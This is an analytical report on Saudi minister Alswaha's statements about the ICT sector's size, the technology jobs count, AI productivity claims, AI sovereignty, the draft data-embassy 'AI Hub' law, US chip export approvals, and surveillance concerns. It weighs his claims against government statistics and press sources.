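Even in the right currency, the size of the ICT market does not measure the sector's share of GDP, because customers' spending includes imported equipment, which adds nothing to Saudi GDP. The International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia Country Commercial Guide*, a US government publication, values the ICT sector at nearly $48 billion, which equals the SAR 180 billion market, and puts it at over 4% of GDP. GASTAT's core tier is only 2.7% of GDP.

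Alswaha also claimed in August that Saudi Arabia now exports technology as well as importing it. GASTAT's figures for ICT goods partly support him. Exports more than doubled in 2024, from SAR 11.8 billion to SAR 25.8 billion, but this includes re-exports, which are imported goods that are then sent abroad again. Imports also rose, to SAR 67.9 billion, so the kingdom still bought more than two and a half times as much as it sold. These figures exclude software and services, where its position could be different.

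### Who holds the 411,000 jobs?

Alswaha said in August 2026 that technology jobs had risen from 150,000 to 410,000, according to Ajel News' *Saudi Arabia tops global digital readiness, tech sector jobs surge* (2026). The article gives no year for the lower figure, but the ministry usually starts such comparisons in 2017 or 2018, so the figure is probably from then.

The ministry counted about 380,000 jobs in 2024 and 411,000 at the end of 2025. SceneNow's *Saudi Digital Workforce Grows to 389,000 With Record Female Employment* gives a figure between the two. One press report put the total at 450,000, but no ministry count supports it. The number Alswaha used in August 2026 is evidently the end-of-2025 count, rounded, so it doesn't reflect hiring since the war began.

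The English edition of the annual report describes these as jobs in the ICT sector, but the Arabic edition, MCIT's *التقرير السنوي لعام 2025م* (2026), describes them as jobs in ICT occupations. A count by occupation includes a programmer at a bank and leaves out an accountant at a phone company. It is a sensible way to measure a country's technical skills, but it cannot show how many people technology companies employ.

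Saudi citizens held 65.57% of the jobs in these occupations in 2025, up from 64.33% a year earlier. If the percentages cover the same workers as the job count, Saudis held about 270,000 of the 411,000 jobs and gained about 25,000 of the 31,000 added that year. Most of the growth seems to have come from citizens, which makes this one of the better results in the ministry's report, because a government can also raise its job total quickly by letting companies recruit abroad.

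Women's share rose from 7% in 2017 (2018 in some ministry statements) to 35.2% in 2025. If the base of 150,000 jobs dates from the same time, women account for about half of the jobs added since. Most of the increase came by 2023, when the share was 34.5%. It rose less than a percentage point over the next two years and missed the 2025 target of 36%.

It is hard to tell how much of this the ministry caused. In 2025 its job fairs and forums placed more than 770 people, and a salary-support scheme for smaller companies covered 265. Companies in its National Technology Development Program have created 20,600 jobs since joining, though some of these companies would surely have hired without help. Training reached far more people, but the largest count, 2.4 million, is for digital awareness and knowledge programmes, which do not by themselves qualify anyone for a technical job.

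GASTAT's digital economy release provides only a partial check on these numbers because it includes pay but no headcount. ICT companies paid their employees SAR 29.2 billion in 2024, about 6% more than the SAR 27.5 billion that Saudi Gazette reported for 2023. The increase could reflect a larger workforce, higher wages or both.

### What AI will do to work

Alswaha talks about AI mainly as a source of productivity and skilled jobs. At Davos in January 2026 he claimed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would raise productivity tenfold. In August he spoke of growing demand for specialists in AI, data, cybersecurity and cloud computing.

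A tenfold gain is believable for some tasks but harder to achieve across a whole job. In its annual report, the ministry promotes a Saudi platform whose agents interview job applicants and answer customers. It says the platform cuts recruitment time by up to 94%, which would make the work almost 17 times faster. But if a recruiter spends half the week on tasks the software speeds up, and the rest takes as long as before, the recruiter's total output less than doubles. To raise a worker's total output tenfold, agents would have to take over at least nine tenths of the job.

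National figures do not yet show anything on that scale. In 2025, 33.1% of Saudi businesses used AI, up 20% from the year before, according to Arab News' *Saudi AI adoption among businesses rises to 33% in 2025* (2026), which cites GASTAT. That year the business sector's revenue grew by 2.3% and its spending on employees by 6.0%. If AI had let companies do much more with the same staff, payroll would probably have grown more slowly than revenue. This is only a rough test, because oil prices affect Saudi revenue and a business can count as an AI user without relying on agents. The figures also predate the agents of 2026.

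If Alswaha is right about productivity, companies that use agents to produce ten times as much per worker will need only a tenth of the staff, unless they can sell far more. The technology occupations in his job count are among the most exposed to such cuts. The information and communications sector had the highest AI use in the GASTAT survey, at 61.1%. New AI jobs could absorb some of those who lose work, but the ministry counted only just over 17,000 data and AI workers in 2025, about 4% of its technology total.

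The government's Digital Economy Policy promises to train Saudis for future jobs and to ensure "justice and protection for workers" in new forms of employment. It does not mention people who lose their jobs to automation, or offer them income or retraining. The ministry's performance indicators include the share of jobs that Saudis and women hold, but not the number of displaced workers.

Such losses are easier to miss because foreigners hold about a third of the technology jobs and generally need an employer to stay in the kingdom. Many who lost their jobs would leave and not be counted as unemployed. Employers could even cut technical staff while the percentage of Saudis rose, and the ministry would record the increase as progress. To show the effect of AI, the ministry would have to publish hiring and job losses separately, by occupation and nationality.

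## What does Alswaha say about sovereignty, trust and the risks of AI?

When Alswaha speaks of trust in AI, he usually means that other countries can rely on Saudi Arabia to supply it. The risk he describes most often is that poorer countries will have to go without AI. On sovereignty, he wants the kingdom to control the AI it uses, but that control depends on hardware it mostly buys from American companies. The regulator he chairs has also drafted a law that would let foreign states keep data in Saudi Arabia under their own laws. The offer depends on whether those states trust Saudi authorities not to interfere with their data.

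### Control over Saudi AI

In his foreword to MCIT's 2025 annual report, Alswaha describes applications built "within the Kingdom, by the Kingdom, for the world". At a Microsoft event in Riyadh in February 2026, he presented Arabic language models as the answer to an "algorithmic gap" because they would serve more than 400 million Arabic speakers, according to MCIT's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Advances Global AI Standing* (2026).

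The kingdom has two main families of such models. SDAIA developed the older one, ALLaM, and made several versions of it by further training Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta, on Arabic and English text. Humain released the newer one, M3, with open weights in August 2026.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run, examine and retrain the model. If a Saudi ministry has a copy of M3's weights, a foreign supplier cannot withdraw the model or change its behavior overnight, as it could with a model the ministry only reaches over the internet. This gives the ministry more control, and may also bring better quality in Arabic.

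Whoever owns a model's weights still needs machines to run it. According to Al Majalla, the partners Humain presented at the LEAP 2026 conference are American, including AMD, Cisco, Amazon Web Services and Qualcomm. If the United States stopped selling chips to Saudi Arabia, M3 would keep running on existing chips, but Humain would struggle to train a competitive successor.

Foreign cloud services also create a legal risk. Microsoft's new region at Dammam will store data in Saudi Arabia, but the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities obtain orders for data that American companies control abroad. A Saudi customer can reduce this risk by encrypting its data and holding the keys itself.

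Participants at an IBM discussion in June 2026 used a stricter test of sovereignty than where data is stored. They asked who controls the infrastructure, models, operations, encryption keys and supply chains "when conditions change", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IBM* (2026). IBM sells products meant to provide this control, but the test is a good one. By that standard, Saudi Arabia controls its own models and the land under its data centres but has much less control over the chips.

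A more relaxed view treats foreign companies as partners in building sovereignty rather than threats to it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Builds its Own Digital Sovereignty Model* gives the example of a distribution centre that Dell, the American computer maker, opened in Dammam in 2024. This view works well while relations with the United States are good, which is when sovereignty matters least. A local centre can speed up deliveries, but it would not help much if the US government banned the sales.

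At a meeting of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a bloc of six Arab monarchies, in Bahrain on 18 October 2026, Alswaha proposed a shared digital network and pooled computing, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia urges GCC to integrate digital networks, computing power* (2026). The state news agency's Arabic dispatch, which Alyaum published, adds that the arrangement should preserve the sovereignty of the members' data. Such an arrangement raises the question of whose law applies when, for example, Kuwaiti records are processed in Riyadh, and the CST had already drafted rules on this.

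### Hosting other countries' data

A "data embassy" is a data centre that stands in one country but falls under the law of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, announced the Saudi version at Davos in January 2025. *Foreign data centres will be secure, promises Saudi minister* (Merani, 2025) reported that foreign data centres would be "fully protected, like embassies".

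The CST published its draft Global AI Hub Law that April and took comments until 14 May. The name is misleading, since AI appears only in the title and the text is about data centres and digital services, as the lawyer O'Connell points out in *Public consultation on Draft “AI Hub” Law*. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the draft's three kinds of hub in *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*.

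| Hub | Who would use it | Legal arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, exclusively | A bilateral agreement sets immunities for staff, premises, communications and data |
| Extended | A foreign operator | Foreign law applies under a bilateral agreement, and the foreign government guarantees the operator's compliance |
| Virtual | Customers of a service provider | The provider designates the law of a country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |

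If a German hospital kept patient records in a virtual hub in Riyadh and the provider had designated German law, German courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over the records. In an ordinary dispute, a Saudi court could not order the provider to hand them over.

The exceptions are broad, though. In a virtual hub, Saudi authorities could "take action" if they reasonably considered that hosting the content might harm the kingdom or another state, or interfere in a state's internal affairs. An exiled opposition group's archive could easily fall under that wording. The Cabinet could also end any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations broke down. The law's protections would then last another 120 days, or any longer period set in the termination notice, while customers moved their data.

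Real embassies have stronger protection. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations obliges a host to respect a mission's premises and archives indefinitely, even if relations end or war breaks out. A government could negotiate similar terms for a private hub, but a company in a virtual hub would depend on the general law. Four months is probably enough time to copy most data, but it may not be enough to find replacement computing power if the world is as short of it as Alswaha argues.

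Lawyers disagree about how useful the scheme would be. Nils Rauer of Pinsent Masons thinks European data and AI rules could apply in a Saudi hub without complex procedures, which would help business between the kingdom and the EU. Ashurst, in *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move*, asks how practical the idea is. That question seems fair, because Saudi Arabia can promise to respect EU law, but the EU decides whether data in Riyadh is adequately protected.

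Some governments seem interested in the concept. At Davos in January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said some countries lack the energy and water for large data centres and could host their data elsewhere if they kept control of access. The World Economic Forum announced a common framework for such arrangements at the same meeting and planned to launch it in Jeddah that April, according to Arab News' *‘AI race is on’* (2026).

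The Saudi law has moved slowly. In a blog post, *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, the data-centre company Introl expected the final text in early 2026, with the law taking effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette. The draft was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026). That source is weak, but if it is right, foreign governments still had no law to rely on more than a year after the consultation closed.

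### Permission to buy American chips

In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, then Nvidia's most advanced. Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department will keep monitoring them, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

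The allowance of 35,000 chips is small compared with the kingdom's plans. Soliman estimates in the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) that one gigawatt of compute needs roughly 500,000 such chips. On that estimate, 35,000 chips would provide about 70 MW, and Humain's goal of 1.9 GW by 2030 would take about 950,000 chips, or 27 times the approved number. Soliman argues that the approval matters more as a precedent, because it created a legal route for larger sales.

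He also asked Washington to publish the security conditions and a timetable for deliveries. Without this information, a company may finish a data centre and then wait for chips that lose value as newer ones appear. The conditions also limit Saudi sovereignty, because a foreign government supervises how a state-owned Saudi company uses some of its most important equipment.

The dependence is mutual. Soliman writes that the United States needs more computing capacity abroad to stay ahead of China, and American chipmakers want the sales. An abrupt cut-off would therefore hurt American interests, though far less than Humain.

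The foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed the main agreement, not Alswaha. He and the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership during the crown prince's visit to Washington that November, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’*. The partnership includes the supply of advanced semiconductors, according to AGSI, a research institute in Washington.

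MCIT's *Communications Minister Discusses Expanding Cooperation on AI Policy and Technological Innovation* (2026) is the official account of Alswaha's meeting with David Sacks at Davos two months later. It refers to "responsible AI" but does not mention chips or export licences. Official summaries of such meetings are often vague, so these topics may still have come up.

Michael Kratsios, the other White House official Alswaha met there, wants the whole world to run on American chips, cloud services and algorithms, according to a statement in CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. A country that accepted all three would have very little bargaining power, even though the technology would be excellent.

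### Courting Washington and Asia

Alswaha also courts Asian companies. In July 2026, he told an audience in Hong Kong that 82% of the world's AI patents come from the East, MCIT reported. Arab News reported that his talks in South Korea later that month covered AI, investment and digital government services. Alibaba Cloud, part of a Chinese technology group, already operates in Saudi Arabia, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026).

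American officials worry that their technology could reach China through such partners. The White House said its November 2025 memorandum with the kingdom would protect American technology "from foreign influence", in a passage that AGSI quotes. Soliman's memo also mentions leakage to "restricted nations". A Chinese company could rent time on American chips in Riyadh and train its models there, without anyone smuggling a chip.

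The investment minister, Khalid Al-Falih, gave the clearest Saudi reply at Davos in January 2026. He acknowledged the American lead but said nobody knew who would be ahead in four or five years, so the kingdom would protect its "optionality". Arab News reported from the panel that Saudi Arabia has backed Chinese, Korean and Japanese companies for this reason while aligning itself with the United States.

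That is a sensible reason to have several suppliers, but it does not address the American concern about who can use the chips. Tencent's planned cloud region and Lenovo's factory are compatible with strict controls if they are kept separate from Humain's American hardware. Publishing the security conditions, as Soliman suggests, would let outsiders judge whether the separation is adequate.

Alswaha has tried to give American companies a stake in Saudi computing. *Saudi Arabia steps up Silicon Valley push to build AI ecosystem* (Al-Kinani, 2026) reports that he held talks with leaders from OpenAI and Dell during a visit to Silicon Valley in September 2026. He also talked with the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia about connecting the start-ups they fund to Humain's computing, according to MCIT's *Communications Minister Discusses Strengthening Saudi Arabia’s AI Partnerships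 in Silicon Valley* (2026). If those start-ups came to depend on Humain, they would have a reason to lobby for continued chip exports.

On the same trip he met the head of TenX Semi to discuss designing chips with AI agents and building design skills in the kingdom. This could eventually reduce Saudi dependence on American designers, but the kingdom would still need foreign factories to make the chips.

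### Trust and unequal access

At Davos, Alswaha spoke on a panel about "Aligning Innovation, Inclusion, and Trust". He called Saudi Arabia a "trusted global partner" and cited its energy, capital, infrastructure and people, according to his ministry. At LEAP in August 2026, he said the kingdom aspired to be the most trusted partner in supplying the AI world with energy and capabilities, Ajel News reported. These resources are reasons to expect that Saudi Arabia can deliver, but a customer would also want to know who can read its data and who has tested the models.

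His remarks on inclusion are more developed. In Geneva in July 2025, at the 160th anniversary of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, he warned of an "existential gap", by which he meant unequal access to AI. People who work on AI safety generally use "existential" for threats to humanity's survival or its control of its own future. He said the digital era had connected 5.5 billion people in 50 years but left out 2.6 billion, and that AI could repeat the pattern through shortages of computing, data and algorithms. He also criticised the small part that developing countries play in writing the rules, according to MCIT's *Saudi Minister Alswaha Stresses the Importance of Decisive Action, International Cooperation* (2025).

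He repeated the argument about the three shortages at a G20 ministerial meeting that September. In July 2026 he went further, saying that the world should recognise access to AI as a human right because a few countries hold most of the data centres and leading models. He said the world had begun to discuss doing the same for internet access. MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Calls for Global Partnership to Bridge AI Gaps* (2026) reports the proposal but does not specify who would have to provide or pay for the access. At LEAP he described AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across the whole economy, that should "leave no one behind".

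Unequal access to AI is a serious problem, and a country with spare energy could help reduce it. Saudi Arabia would also profit, since it hopes to sell the computing. But a Saudi hub would give poorer countries access without control. They would depend on Saudi Arabia much as Saudi Arabia depends on the United States, a position Alswaha does not want for his own country. Open models such as M3 do more for poorer countries' independence, at least for those that can afford the computers to run them.

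Alswaha is not the kingdom's only representative on AI governance. In June 2026, SDAIA represented Saudi Arabia when it first took part as a member in the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in GPAI Paris Meeting for First Time as Member* (2026). The ministry claims that the kingdom led the G20 to adopt principles for trustworthy AI, but this is doubtful because the G20 adopted them in 2019 under Japan's presidency, a year before Saudi Arabia's.

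### Safety and surveillance

The kingdom has chosen King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) to lead its work on AI safety and security, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Highlights Efforts to Bridge Intelligent Era Gaps at G20 Meeting* (2025). This is the most specific safety measure in these speeches, but the statement gives no budget or testing programme and does not say whether KAUST could stop the release of a dangerous model.

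In Geneva, Alswaha called for AI to be "fair, safe, and inclusive", and in Riyadh in February 2026 he spoke of accuracy and reliability in vital sectors. The ministry's accounts of his speeches in Geneva, at the G20, at Davos and in July 2026 do not mention criminal misuse, surveillance or loss of control over AI systems. These accounts are short and promotional, so he may have said more than they record. The ministry has also announced that Saudi Arabia ranks first in the world for "AI security, privacy, and encryption", without naming the index behind that ranking.

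Control over AI will become a more practical question as the kingdom automates its transport. Hussain (2026), in *Saudi Arabia’s AI ambitions put human oversight in focus*, asks how much authority machines should have as AI spreads through transport and logistics. The answer will have to cover Humain's planned self-driving trucks, including who is responsible when one crashes.

Companies already sell surveillance technology. Al Majalla reported that at LEAP 2026 the Saudi company Tahakom showed AI for monitoring crowds, along with drones and vehicle-tracking systems. Such tools can prevent deadly crushes in a country that receives millions of pilgrims. They can also help the police find people at protests, which Saudi Arabia bans.

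In 2023 Human Rights Watch raised a related objection to cloud computing, urging Microsoft to hold off on its Saudi data centre until the company could show how it would avoid contributing to abuses. Human Rights Watch cited the Saudi government's record of infiltrating technology platforms and spying on dissidents. In 2022 an American jury had convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about the government's critics. Microsoft went ahead and built the data centres.

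In Geneva, Alswaha pointed to the kingdom's progress on data protection rules. Such rules can restrain companies, but critics worry mainly about the state's access to data. The draft hub law would give foreign customers some protection from that access. It would do little for Saudis, because a virtual hub could only apply the law of a country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated. A Saudi newspaper based in Riyadh could not keep its data there under German law, as a German company could.
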